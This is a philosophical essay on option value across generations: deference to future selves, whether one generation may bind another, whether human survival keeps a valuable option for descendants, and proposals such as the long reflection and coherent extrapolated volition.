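Most of us believe that values have improved over the past few centuries, but this belief is weak evidence that they will go on improving unless we can say something about how they changed. We are judging the change by the values it produced. If values had changed at random, with no learning at all, each generation would still tend to find its grandparents' views closer to its own than those of people five centuries earlier, and would be tempted to see history as progress.

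Pettigrew suggests looking at how a person's opinions change. Someone who has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be very confident that they are floating in outer space, but that gives them no reason to believe it now. He therefore considers a principle on which people should defer to their future opinions only if they expect those opinions to be rational and to develop rationally from their present ones. He thinks Fernando's change, at least as most of us would imagine it, doesn't meet this condition, and that Fernando should sign. That seems a little hasty, since Fernando might spend the next thirty years finding out how much his children need the money. But if he knows only that people tend to become less generous to strangers as they age, he has little reason to defer to his later opinion.

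A change can also pass the test without being an improvement. Fernando's partner, Franklin, now prefers health charities to educational ones and expects to prefer educational ones when he retires. He considers both views reasonable, and won't have learned anything that favours the later one. Pettigrew takes this to show that the principle is too strong, because a rational future opinion need not be a better-informed one. But Franklin values both kinds of charity, so even by his present standard he loses little by letting his older self choose between them.

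When we can't inspect the reasoning, a track record can help. Pettigrew borrows an example from Titelbaum and Kopec in which ten people judge a series of claims from the same evidence. On each claim, nine are right and one is wrong, and who is wrong varies unpredictably, so each person is right 90% of the time. Suppose you judge that a claim is true and then learn that another member, picked at random, disagrees. One of you is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so your confidence should fall from 90% to 50%. If we trusted our successors' judgment about the project as much as our own, learning that they disagreed with us would similarly put q at 1/2. To close the option, we would need a reason to think them less reliable than we are.

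Such a reason could come from how their values spread. It would be a bad sign if people came to like the project mainly because its owners profited from it, or because critics had lost their jobs. It would be a better sign if people with different interests and starting points came to like it independently, or if they could point to something we had overlooked and would recognize as important.

The later chooser's own satisfaction is much weaker evidence that the choice was good. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait, but if she waits, she will be just as glad she did. Her gladness comes from the choice and can't show that it was a good one. In *As Judged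 by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same difficulty in law and policy. When a choice transforms people, they may be happy with it whichever way they choose, so it is hard to test a policy that influences the choice by whether it makes them better off in their own judgment. Pettigrew's paper on nudges raises the worry that people may approve of having been steered only because the steering changed their values.

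L. A. Paul's work also suggests why some real learning would fail a test based on explanation. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes people's core preferences and teaches them what something is like, which they could not have known otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives becoming a parent as her main example. If she is right, a new parent might learn something important about the value of family life but be unable to explain it to a childless friend, who would see only that the parent's values had changed. Critics reply that people can learn a good deal about parenthood beforehand, for instance by looking after a much younger sibling. This is plausible for parenthood but less so for gaining a new sense. The more our successors' experiences differ from ours, the less we should treat their failure to persuade us as evidence of drift.

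Even an imperfect test can be useful if the present chooser builds it into the option. Suppose q is only 30%, so that leaving the project freely open is worth −4. The present chooser could instead allow it on condition that later people first convince an independent panel that their predecessors overlooked something. If 80% of those who have learned something would pass and 20% of those who have drifted would, the option is worth

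0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = +1.

If choosers whose standards have drifted can persuade the panel half the time, the option's value falls to −1.1. The arrangement also depends on the panel's standards not drifting along with everyone else's.

### Giving each set of values some weight

Pettigrew treats a single person as a group of past, present and future selves, and proposes that the person choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values those selves give it. This does not require deciding which selves have learned and which have drifted. In his example, Aneri is choosing between conservation work and the police. She has always valued the conservation job at 6 and would go on doing so if she took it. She values police work at 2, but if she joined the police she would come to value it at 18. Under this proposal, she should join only if her future self gets more than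 a quarter of the total weight.

Pettigrew rejects the idea that all selves should count equally. Suppose someone's past and present selves value life in an oppressive society at 2 and life in a somewhat reformed one at 4. They could work for reform, or they could adapt until they valued the oppression at 10. Equal weights favor adapting, which scores (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7, while reform scores 4. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present ones. This also lets Fernando sign away the 10%, however strongly his older self would object. The suggestion follows Parfit's treatment of the young Russian nobleman.

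Pettigrew also argues that past values can deserve weight. In his example, Roshni's grandmother gave up many of her own interests for Roshni's education and hoped she would go to university. Roshni could reasonably let that hope count in her decision, and he argues that accepting a just benefit from someone's sacrifice can even create an obligation to give their wishes some weight. He thinks the same holds for sacrifices by one's own past selves.

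If a weighting like this applied between generations, a later chooser who valued the project at +10 in both states would make it worth 20w − 10, where w is the later chooser's share of the weight. The formula for q looks the same, but q is the probability that the later chooser is right, while w is the weight they get whether or not they are right. This difference matters for the symmetry objection. Weighting by closeness is a reasonable way to stay true to one's commitments in a career or a pension, but between generations it gives the least weight to the people most likely to have noticed a serious moral mistake. A slaveholder who gave less weight to people with distant values, for example, would have given very little to abolitionists.

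### Choice for the chooser's own sake

Later people may also have a claim to decide for themselves, whether or not they decide well. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) distinguishes the intrinsic value of freedom from its usefulness in getting other things. In his example, a person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but only the first has chosen to. If choosing is valuable in itself, removing an option that nobody would take can still make people worse off, whereas in the standard model it does them no harm.

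Arrow (2006), in *Freedom and Social Choice*, finds difficulties in attempts to value freedom separately from outcomes, and mildly favours interpreting it as flexibility. This is close to Kreps's reason for preferring a longer menu. Interpreting freedom this way makes it valuable to later people by their own standard, but adds no value for the act of choosing itself.

Freedom is difficult to measure. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* compares three ways of ranking menus: by the number of options, by the best item according to one set of preferences, and by how the menu does across several possible sets of preferences. Counting options would rank ten brands of soap above a choice between a school and a hospital. Choice can also be valued too highly. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, reports G. A. Cohen's complaint that Sen has an "athletic" image of the person, on which life is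 good only to the extent that people actively choose most of it. Someone who never catches malaria because other people drained the swamp is no worse off for not having chosen that protection.

Westeren argues for leaving future people a wide range of options because we can't predict what they will value, but can be fairly sure that they will differ from one another. A wide range is more likely to include what each of them needs, so the argument doesn't depend on choice being valuable in itself. Westeren also thinks that deliberately shaping their preferences would disrespect their autonomy. If shaping them were acceptable, we could leave future people a world of astroturf and plastic trees, an example he takes from Brian Barry, and rely on them to get used to it. If they were content there, their preferences would be satisfied, but they might still have lost something. He accepts, though,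 that there is a strong reason not to preserve things that are harmful now, even if they have some option value.

### Whether one generation may bind another

People who think later generations have a right to choose will object to binding them even when the option at stake has negative value. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not use it up or control it after death. He reasoned that a dead man has no natural right to burden his land with debts, and that a generation has no more rights than its members. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and concluded that every public debt, law and constitution should lapse after 19 years.

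Jefferson anticipated the reply that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He thought this was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can block repeal, so a law may remain in force long after it has lost its majority. Paine trusted repeal more. In *The Rights of Man*, he answered Edmund Burke, who had cited the English Parliament's promise in 1688 to submit itself and its posterity to the Crown "for ever". Paine held that no generation could have such a power, and that the wrong lay in trying to remove the option of repeal. He thought ordinary laws stay legitimate because the living could repeal them and do not.

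In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit improvements made by the dead as well as the earth in its natural state, and that whoever benefits can fairly be asked to carry some of the burdens. A war debt may have saved people not yet born from conquest, and might take more than 19 years to repay. If all laws expired on a fixed date, property would lose value as the date approached and people would fight over what came next. Madison preferred to infer consent from the absence of objection, as Paine later did. But he still liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on successors.

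Madison has the better practical argument, and he adds the useful condition that the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits. A generation that closes one dangerous option and leaves its successors richer, safer and better informed has a much stronger defence than one that closes options to preserve its own way of life. Paine's objection has more force against physical changes than against laws, because later people can ignore a clause that claims to bind them for ever but can't undo the extinction of a species. Permanent losses therefore need at least as strong a justification as permanent laws.

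How far the right to choose should offset a negative option value depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the later chooser will always go ahead with the project, at an average loss of 10 by the present chooser's standard, and the later people value being free to decide at 4. If the whole loss is the present chooser's dislike of how the later people would live, it is hard to see why it should count in full. If it counts at a quarter, the loss is 2.5 and the option is worth 4 − 2.5 = +1.5. But if 6 of the 10 is harm to people who have no say in the decision, that part has to count in full. The other 4, still counted at a quarter, adds a loss of 1, so the option is worth 4 − 6 − 1 = −3.

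The case for letting later people choose is strongest for matters such as religion, art and how to live, where they mostly bear the consequences themselves. It did not justify slaveholding, because the slaves had a claim to freedom too. It is also weak when a generation wants to do something that later generations can't reverse. Jefferson wanted the French constitution to declare that not even the whole nation could contract a debt lasting more than 19 years, which would have removed an option from each generation to protect the next generation's options. A generation that claims the right to settle permanently how everyone after it will live is claiming the power that Paine denied to the Parliament of 1688. Earlier generations can try to prevent that without denying its right to govern itself.

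## Whether survival keeps a valuable option open for our descendants

Human extinction would be more permanent than any law or debt, because nobody would be left to undo it. It is therefore the largest case to which people have applied the argument for keeping options open. Our descendants will probably know more than we do about what is worth having. If they conclude that civilization does more harm than good, they can still wind it down, but nobody could bring humanity back from extinction.

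This argument is meant for people who doubt that the long-run future will be good, since most people already want humanity to survive. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die in any case, many of them horribly, so the main difference with extinction is that nobody lives on after them. How much worse that makes extinction depends on what would have happened otherwise. A civilization that took factory farms or wild animals to other planets might multiply suffering, and some moral views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness.

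### Why a pessimist might still want humanity to survive

Nick Bostrom put the argument forward in 2013 and William MacAskill in 2014. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, breaks Bostrom's version into steps, which come to this:

1. We are deeply unsure what we should ultimately aim for.
2. When people are this unsure, keeping their ability to recognize what is valuable, and to steer by it, has great option value.
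3. So keeping that ability has great option value.
4. Preventing extinction keeps that ability.
5. So preventing extinction has great option value.

Bostrom was writing about all existential catastrophes, which include any permanent and drastic failure to realize humanity's potential. He held that avoiding them is necessary for powerful descendants to use their powers wisely. Rozendal points out that this doesn't make it sufficient, and rejects the second premise because being able to steer the future is worth little unless the people steering it will do so well.

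In MacAskill's version of the argument, we are 80% confident that adding people to the world is bad and 20% confident that it is equally good, and 200 trillion more people will live if humanity survives. On today's evidence, extinction has the higher expected value. But suppose 300 years of research would settle the question. Another 30 billion people would live during those years, an expected loss of 24 billion units if each life counts as one. There is also a 20% chance of discovering that the 200 trillion lives are good, an expected gain of 40 trillion units, so waiting for the answer is much better than extinction now.

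This assumes that our descendants will stop if the answer is bad, perhaps by letting the population shrink. Let r be the probability that they would. Ignoring the 300 years, and counting 200 trillion lives as one unit, survival is worth

0.2 − 0.8(1 − r),

which is positive only if r is above 75%. MacAskill's example in effect sets r at 1. Someone who is 90% confident that the future is bad needs r to be above 89%, while someone who is 60% confident needs only 33%. At even odds, any r above zero is enough. So the more pessimistic people are, the more they need the argument, and the more reliable their descendants have to be for it to work.

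### Able and willing to stop

Rozendal accepts that nobody knows whether civilization will do good, and that losing it would be hard to reverse. His doubt is whether later people will act on what they learn, so he sorts future versions of humanity by whether they could change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad:

| | Able to change course | Unable to change course |
|---|---|---|
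| Motivated to | They hold a real option, but their future probably looks good | They may see the problem but can't act on it |
| Not motivated to | They have the power to stop and don't use it | They neither would nor could stop |

Ability here includes coordination as well as technology. Only people in the top left cell hold an option with any value to a pessimist. But a humanity wise enough to recognize a bad future, and powerful and coordinated enough to avoid it, is unlikely to be heading for one. The futures that worry pessimists mostly come from people who are powerful but unwise or uncoordinated.

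Rozendal allows for exceptions. A wise and capable humanity might find that its future was bad and that it could improve it only by ending it. Or a small group of altruists might be able to end a bad future when everyone else would not. But such a group could also end a civilization that had a wonderful future, so the option could easily make things worse.

People may also lose the ability to stop. The decision that matters most to this debate is whether to settle space, since a civilization spread over many star systems could hold far more people and animals than Earth ever will. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a 2023 forum post, quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's warning that if settlers leave before humanity has thought the matter through, the distances between their civilizations could make it very hard to coordinate on anything. Better knowledge would then be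 much less useful, so the option to decide later about settling space lasts only as long as everyone waits.

According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, our descendants would decide better than we could only if they had better values, a better idea of what settling space would be like, or more willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. To hold back from settling space, they would have to reach a fairly high threshold on all of these, so a small improvement in each wouldn't be enough. They might have to give up large economic gains, and they would have to stop every group that could launch a settlement on its own, just as one country could try to cool the planet without the agreement of the others. If 100 groups could each start settling and each independently had a 99% chance of holding back, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them held back.

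### Like-minded, indifferent and opposed descendants

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare later people's preferences with our reflected preferences. Parallel preferences match ours, while people with anti-parallel preferences value exactly what we disvalue. People with orthogonal preferences care about things we don't, and are indifferent to what we care about. These three groups are the like-minded, opposed and indifferent choosers of the earlier sections.

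They expect future people's preferences to be somewhere between parallel and orthogonal to ours. If future people care about moral reflection, they should be better at it than we are, because they would have more intelligence, evidence and time. If they don't, or if reflection leads them to different conclusions from one another, their values may drift. Digital minds might drift especially far, because nothing like the shared structure of human brains would keep their values similar. Drift is still unlikely to make their values exactly opposed to ours, because there are so many other things they could want.

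That is limited comfort, because indifference can do enormous harm. Factory farming grew out of a taste for meat, and few of the people who built it wanted animals to suffer. People with orthogonal aims can also want opposite policies. Conservationists don't want wild animals to suffer, and some people who worry about that suffering have nothing against ecosystems as such, but the two groups may still disagree about whether to destroy a habitat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that such groups have much more room for compromise than groups whose aims are truly opposed, but powerless animals cannot bargain.

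An example with invented numbers shows what this does to option value. Suppose we are equally likely, on reflection, to adopt a disvalue-focused view, which cares mainly about preventing bad things, or a balanced view that also values creating good ones. And suppose the people who control the future are equally likely to be indifferent to what we care about or to share our reflected preferences exactly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assign these values to settling space:

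| Our view after reflection | Indifferent actors | Good actors who must settle | Good actors who can abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 | 100 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, the average is −3.75 when nobody can abstain. When good actors can abstain, the average rises to −1.25, so the option adds 2.5. The option helps only where good actors hold a disvalue-focused view and would otherwise have settled at a loss of 10. The loss of 100 remains because indifferent actors could also abstain but have no reason to.

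In this example, changing who is in control makes much more difference than giving good actors the option to abstain. With that option, control by good actors is worth 50 on average, while control by indifferent actors is worth −52.5. Raising the chance that good actors are in control from 50% to about 52.5% would add as much value as the option does. The option lowers the break-even chance of good actors only from 54% to 51%.

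Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the question with a range of possible futures. When they were 90% confident that the future's value lay between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07. That is about a third of what a perfect chooser could provide. If the possible values followed a bell curve centred on zero with the same 90% range, a later chooser who always knew the value and always stopped when it was negative would make the option worth about 0.22. The inputs are guesses, but the result counts against both the idea that option value settles the matter and the idea that there is none.

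The option is worth more if our doubts about the future are mainly moral. If we can't tell whether a disvalue-focused view is right, and we trust our descendants to find out and act on the answer, leaving the decision to them has considerable value. But if we doubt the future because we expect its people to be selfish, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think leaving the decision to them has no option value.

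### Being able to abstain and being able to do anything

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this kind of option value is very unlikely to be negative, unlike many of the earlier examples, because they define it narrowly. They mean the value of later people being able to decide against settling space if they judge that settling would be bad from an altruistic perspective. This option would do harm only if those people decided against settling for altruistic reasons when settling would be good by our reflected preferences. Altruists could make that mistake, for example by adopting a disvalue-focused view that we would reject on reflection. But people who decide against settling on moral grounds are more likely to do so when settling would be bad than when it would be good.

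A general power to choose among all possible strategies is different, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that it can have negative value if later people have bad values or worse judgment. Survival gives our descendants this general power. They could abstain from settling space, but they could also settle it badly or lose control of what they started. One reader of the 2023 post called this "option disvalue".

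The positive option value of being able to abstain therefore doesn't show that survival has positive option value. In the invented example, being able to abstain is worth +2.5, but survival as a whole is worth −1.25. Different numbers could make survival's value positive, but mainly because good actors were likely or did a great deal of good, and only slightly because they were able to stop.

### What is left of the argument

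In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) calls a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, following it mainly means making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly means bringing about very good ones. He compares four futures: the world as it is now, a paradise on Earth, a paradise spread over many galaxies, and suffering spread over many galaxies. The largest difference in value is between the galactic paradise and the other three for upside-focused views, and between galactic suffering and the other three for downside-focused views. Extinction would prevent humans from bringing about either galactic outcome.

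Some people argued that even a 1% to 20% credence in upside-focused views should make preventing extinction a top priority, since our descendants could still act on a downside-focused view if it turned out to be right. Gloor replies that this protects downside-focused values only in a future run by careful altruists who are willing to change course, and such people would already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. He worries that events will pass a point of no return by accident, leaving nobody careful in charge to deal with the risk later.

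The 2023 post restates this objection and quotes Gloor at length, including three points that he thinks still favour keeping the option. One is that some risk of a bad future remains even after long and careful reflection. In the invented example, this risk is the loss of 10 that good actors avoid by abstaining, and the option's value depends directly on the size of that loss. If settling would have led to a loss of 60 for good actors, being able to abstain would add 15 instead of 2.5. But such a large loss would need explaining, since people with our reflected preferences would presumably take great care over how they settled.

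Gloor also accepts that our descendants may learn something that changes the whole question, such as that the worst risk is failing to prevent suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put rough numbers on this, guessing a 20% chance that we will discover the universe is already full of beings or things we care about. They suppose that future people would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing the harm they found. On these numbers, if future people put 40 times as much into altruistic projects as into deliberately harmful ones, they would prevent about twice as much harm as they created.

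The authors call these wild guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If the ratio of altruistic to harmful effort is below about 21 to 1, future people create more harm than they prevent. The calculation also counts only deliberate harm, whereas Gloor is mainly worried about accidents and indifference. He thinks failing to rescue others is a small part of the risk because the observable universe looks empty. The possibility that there are others to rescue is still a good reason not to treat today's estimate as final.

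His last point is that if many people come to hold upside-focused views after reflection, they will help shape the future, so it may also be one that such views rate highly. Suppose that in the invented example a balanced view goes with good actors 70% of the time, and a disvalue-focused view goes with indifferent actors just as often. The average value of survival then rises from −1.25 to −0.75, but the ability to abstain adds only 1.5 instead of 2.5, since good actors now have less occasion to use it. In this example, the correlation makes survival look better mainly because the future itself is better, and only indirectly because of anything our descendants might decide to stop.

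Gloor concludes that option value can't make preventing extinction a top priority for someone with only a small credence in upside-focused views, but that it becomes highly relevant once that credence is reasonably large. This seems right, and it fits the calculation with r. People who are nearly evenly divided about the future can benefit from leaving the choice to quite unreliable descendants, but committed pessimists benefit only if descendants are very reliable, which pessimists have little reason to expect. Another reader of the 2023 post is even less hopeful and expects humanity to often choose the opposite of what that reader would.

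### When nobody can estimate the value of the future

More recent discussion has turned to the view that the long-run effects of survival are too uncertain to estimate at all. Rozendal had already called an estimate of the future's value fragile if new information could easily change its sign. A single consideration that nobody has thought of yet could do this, and another could then change the sign back. Rozendal recommends acting on the best available guess anyway, because refusing to choose is also a choice. Others think that a guess this fragile should not guide anyone.

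In online discussions in 2025 and 2026, defenders of survival appealed to option value. They argued that extinction rules out any correction of our mistakes, and that survival preserves the ability to solve problems we can't yet foresee. On this view, people can follow the principle of preserving options without forecasting whether the future will be good.

Critics correctly replied that the principle relies on a prediction that people who keep the ability to solve problems will, on the whole, use it to make things better. If nobody knows how likely they are to use it well, we can't tell whether the option has positive value. Uncertainty about the world can make an option more valuable, but uncertainty about the later chooser has no such general effect.

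Someone could instead value humanity's survival for its own sake, whatever people go on to do. This view is coherent, and many people probably hold it, but it isn't an argument from option value, and it doesn't claim that survival makes the world better for everyone in it. One could also set aside the long-run effects that nobody can assess and act on the effects that people can assess. Some people use this approach to support reducing animal suffering in the near term. It also supports preventing catastrophes, since anything that ended humanity would kill billions of people now alive.

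The debate has also moved from whether humanity survives to how good its future would be. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, announced a written discussion of such questions and suggested asking whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction. Broad moral support is a real advantage of working on survival, since people who agree on little else can agree on it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Bostrom's view that people who care about the long term should concentrate only on avoiding existential catastrophe. That exclusive focus would be justified if likely futures fell into two sharply separated classes of value. The paper objects that people can also substantially influence the long-term future in other ways. If so, much of the future's value is still undecided even if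 humanity survives.

### Successors who are not our descendants

If humanity died out, somebody else might still settle space later. Extinction therefore may not leave an empty universe with a value of zero, as is usually assumed. The present chooser has to compare two possible later choosers, our descendants and whoever might settle space instead, and possibly neither would be much like us.

The most familiar alternative is a human society that rebuilds after a global catastrophe. Most disasters that could kill everyone, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, are far more likely to leave survivors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, drawing on Nick Beckstead, think that a rebuilt society would probably have worse values than ours. Humanity's recent social progress looks unusually promising by historical standards, and nobody understands its causes well enough to be confident that it would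 resume. Survivors competing for scarce resources might also develop dangerous technology in a hurry. Paul Christiano, who is more optimistic, expects a civilization that keeps reflecting to reach good values eventually, and thinks a successful recovery would restore most of what humanity could do for others.

If Beckstead is right, descendants who might have used the option well could use it badly after a catastrophe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. The estimate is rough, but it matters because a policy that reduces one risk usually reduces the other.

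If no humans survive, another species might develop technology, though some causes of human extinction would leave no complex life from which one could evolve. Rozendal cites an estimate that Earth will remain habitable for complex life for another few hundred million to a billion years, so the loss of civilization might not be permanent. Human extinction would still be irreversible in the sense that matters for option value, because nobody could look at new evidence and decide to bring humanity back.

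Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare human and non-human settlement as follows. Let V and D be the value and disvalue that human settlement would create, and let p be the probability that others settle space if humans die out. Extinction is then worth p times the net value of the others' settlement, instead of zero. They assume that the ratio of value to disvalue would be r times as high for non-humans as for humans, and the total of value and disvalue a times as large, with r and a both between 0 and 1. (This r is unrelated to the earlier one.) Non-humans are less likely to share our reflected preferences, so they should produce a worse ratio, but they may also produce less of anything we care about. This gives

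value of extinction = p × a(V + D) × (rV/D − 1)/(rV/D + 1).

Suppose a is 0.8 and p is 30%. A pessimist expects human settlement to create 40 units of value and 60 of disvalue, and an optimist expects the reverse.

| Who is judging | Human settlement | Non-human settlement | Extinction | Survival compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, r = 2/3 | −20 | −31 | −9 | −11 |
| Optimist, r = 2/3 | +20 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
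| Optimist, r = 0.9 | +20 | +12 | +4 | +16 |

If another civilization might settle space in our absence, the pessimist must always become less opposed to human survival, because anyone who expects humans to do badly in space should expect others to do at least as badly relative to their size. The optimist may become more or less supportive of survival, depending on whether the other civilization would be bad or merely less good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think someone evenly divided between optimism and pessimism should favour reducing extinction risk more.

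The adjustment doesn't turn most pessimists into supporters of survival. In the first row, it would do so only if p were above 65%. A species that had to evolve first would also start much later and probably reach less of space, which lowers the effective p. There is also reason to doubt the ranking of the two civilizations. Several early readers told Brauner and Grosse-Holz that they did not expect their reflected preferences to depend on anything specifically human. Another species might be better than us at some things that matter, such as coordination. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention intelligent ants, which might be less likely than humans to build an AI they couldn't control.

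If extraterrestrials already exist, human survival could affect what they can do. The forum post *questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* lists futures in which humans oppress an alien civilization, are oppressed by one, or wipe out aliens who could have done more good than humans ever would. It cites European colonialism as a precedent for such encounters. Keeping our own options open might therefore take options away from aliens. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, since nobody knows whether any aliens are within reach, let alone what they value.

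### Why this is no case for extinction

If option value adds little to the case for preventing extinction, that does not imply that extinction would be good or that anyone should be less concerned to prevent it, because option value is only one of many considerations. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is small, but still conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk are good in expectation on many consequentialist views. They find such efforts roughly neutral even on the most sceptical view they can construct, an unusual and strongly disvalue-focused one held with near certainty. The 2023 post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and explicitly does not recommend considering raising the risk of extinction.

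The average of −1.25 is no guide to action either. It leaves out the claims of people alive now, who would all die in an extinction. It also comes from four made-up numbers, and raising the chance of good actors by two percentage points would make it positive. Anyone acting on a negative estimate would have to be confident that their standard was right and that almost no future people would learn better. Slaveholders took the same position on abolition, but extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

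A deliberate attempt to cause extinction would probably also fail, since most threats to humanity are more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction. The most likely result would be a traumatized and divided society, just as able to settle space but less able to decide wisely whether to do so. People with different moral views would have much less reason to trust one another, and Gloor regards cooperation between them as a strong reason to look for ways of reducing suffering that most value systems would approve of.

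## Whether a humanity that has reflected would choose well

Pessimists worry most about futures in which powerful but unwise people are in charge. Some philosophers therefore want humanity to become wiser by spending a long time thinking about what is worth doing before it does anything as hard to undo as settling space. People who had done this would be about the best later choosers anyone could hope for. If we should expect bad results from leaving the future even to them, it would be hard to defend leaving it to anyone.

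### Three proposals for a wiser chooser

MacAskill described a "long reflection" in a 2018 interview, and the philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In Ord's plan, humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction and keeps it low. It then takes its time to work out what it wants before trying to achieve it. People should be fairly confident about the broad shape of their aim before each step that could lock in the future's course, but they need not settle every moral question first. MacAskill suggested that the reflection might take a million years. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), suggested perhaps tens of thousands.

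The long reflection adds time to learn to the idea of keeping options open, along with an order in which to do things. Safety has to come first because small risks add up over a long wait. Humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection if the risk of extinction is one in 10,000 each year, and a 99% chance if it is one in a million.

An older proposal, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), specifies whose reflection counts and how. It starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI far more capable than any human should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. The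 AI would act on these wishes where they agreed, and leave options open where the answer depended on decisions humanity had not yet made.

Yudkowsky also suggested that such an AI should need less evidence to prevent something than to promote it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

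The newest proposal comes from MacAskill again, now at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a stage on the way, at which society is heading for one of the best possible futures even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. His provisional list of the conditions that would help a society steer itself well has five items:

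- a wide variety of futures remain possible;
- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values;
- better arguments win out over time in public deliberation;
- decision-making processes help people achieve what they value;
- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

Only the first item concerns which options are available. The next three concern the quality of the later chooser, which can make an option's value negative. The last is a commitment because it removes the option of dismantling the others.

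One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested aiming for viatopia "all the way down", meaning a society that never settles on a final answer about how to live. This would guard against confidently choosing the wrong answer. But in the standard model, an option that nobody will ever use has no value, so a society that always postponed the decision would gain nothing from what it learned. It would do better to act on its best current view in ways that later people could revise.

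### Holding the world still

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that many small, ordinary choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries, he thinks, would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to world government. People who grew up in a static world of discussion might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it, perhaps forever. Hanson also quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why people who could do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

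*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum reply, attributes the disagreement to values. It says Hanson has little interest in making the distant future good by present human standards, so he sees the costs of waiting and not the benefit. This may explain his lack of enthusiasm, but it doesn't answer his objection, because people who do want the future to reflect present values have the most reason to worry that a long freeze would change those values.

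A better reply is to ask for less. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favour of the idea, says Ord never meant that progress should stop for 1,000 years. It asks only that humanity think carefully before transforming the universe, and it predicts that AI will do more thinking in a few years than people could in 1,000. A ten-year ban on settling space would leave most of life free to change, so Hanson's objection has much less force against it. But the ban would still need enforcing, and the forum entry *Long reflection* notes that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open often conflict. For instance, creating an institution strong enough to stop every dangerous project would already settle some questions about freedom.

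### Where reflection starts

Suppose humanity does manage to reflect. The argument for leaving the choice to it then has four premises:

1. Reflection starts from acceptable values.
2. It responds to good reasons, and not to clever persuasion or to whichever values spread fastest.
3. People who start from different values reach similar conclusions.
4. They act on those conclusions.

If the four premises were independent and each 90% likely, all four would hold only 66% of the time. That is just below the 2/3 chance of an informed ally needed in the earlier example. But that example assumed that anyone else would always go ahead with the project, and the failure of a premise need not be that harmful.

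The reader of the 2023 forum post who expected humanity's choices often to be the opposite of their own also offered a thought experiment about the starting point of reflection. In it, a civilization of paperclip maximizers, imaginary agents that want only to fill the universe with paperclips, puts this off to hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether they should make staples instead. The reader did not find this reassuring.

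Reflection improves a choice only by the standards that guide the reflection. Paperclip maximizers who wait before choosing a color might discover that they prefer blue to green, so waiting has positive option value by their standard. It has none by ours, because a universe full of blue paperclips is as bad as one full of green ones. Even if the maximizers satisfied every item on MacAskill's list, and debated patiently until the better argument won, we would still want to take the option away from them.

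The example doesn't show that people are like this, because a paperclip maximizer has one fixed goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on idealized values Forethought cites, describes human values and habits of thought as a jumble with no single goal written down anywhere. Someone who starts with a jumble can come to reject part of it, as many people have rejected cruelties they grew up with.

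The example also assumes that no argument could persuade the maximizers to give up paperclips. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, questions the common view that humans would converge with one another on reflection but AIs and aliens would not. If only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, shared human nature is too vague to lead everyone to it. Something outside us would have to, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and it might influence other minds too. If they are right, the fact that a later chooser is human is weaker evidence than most people assume that it will agree with us.

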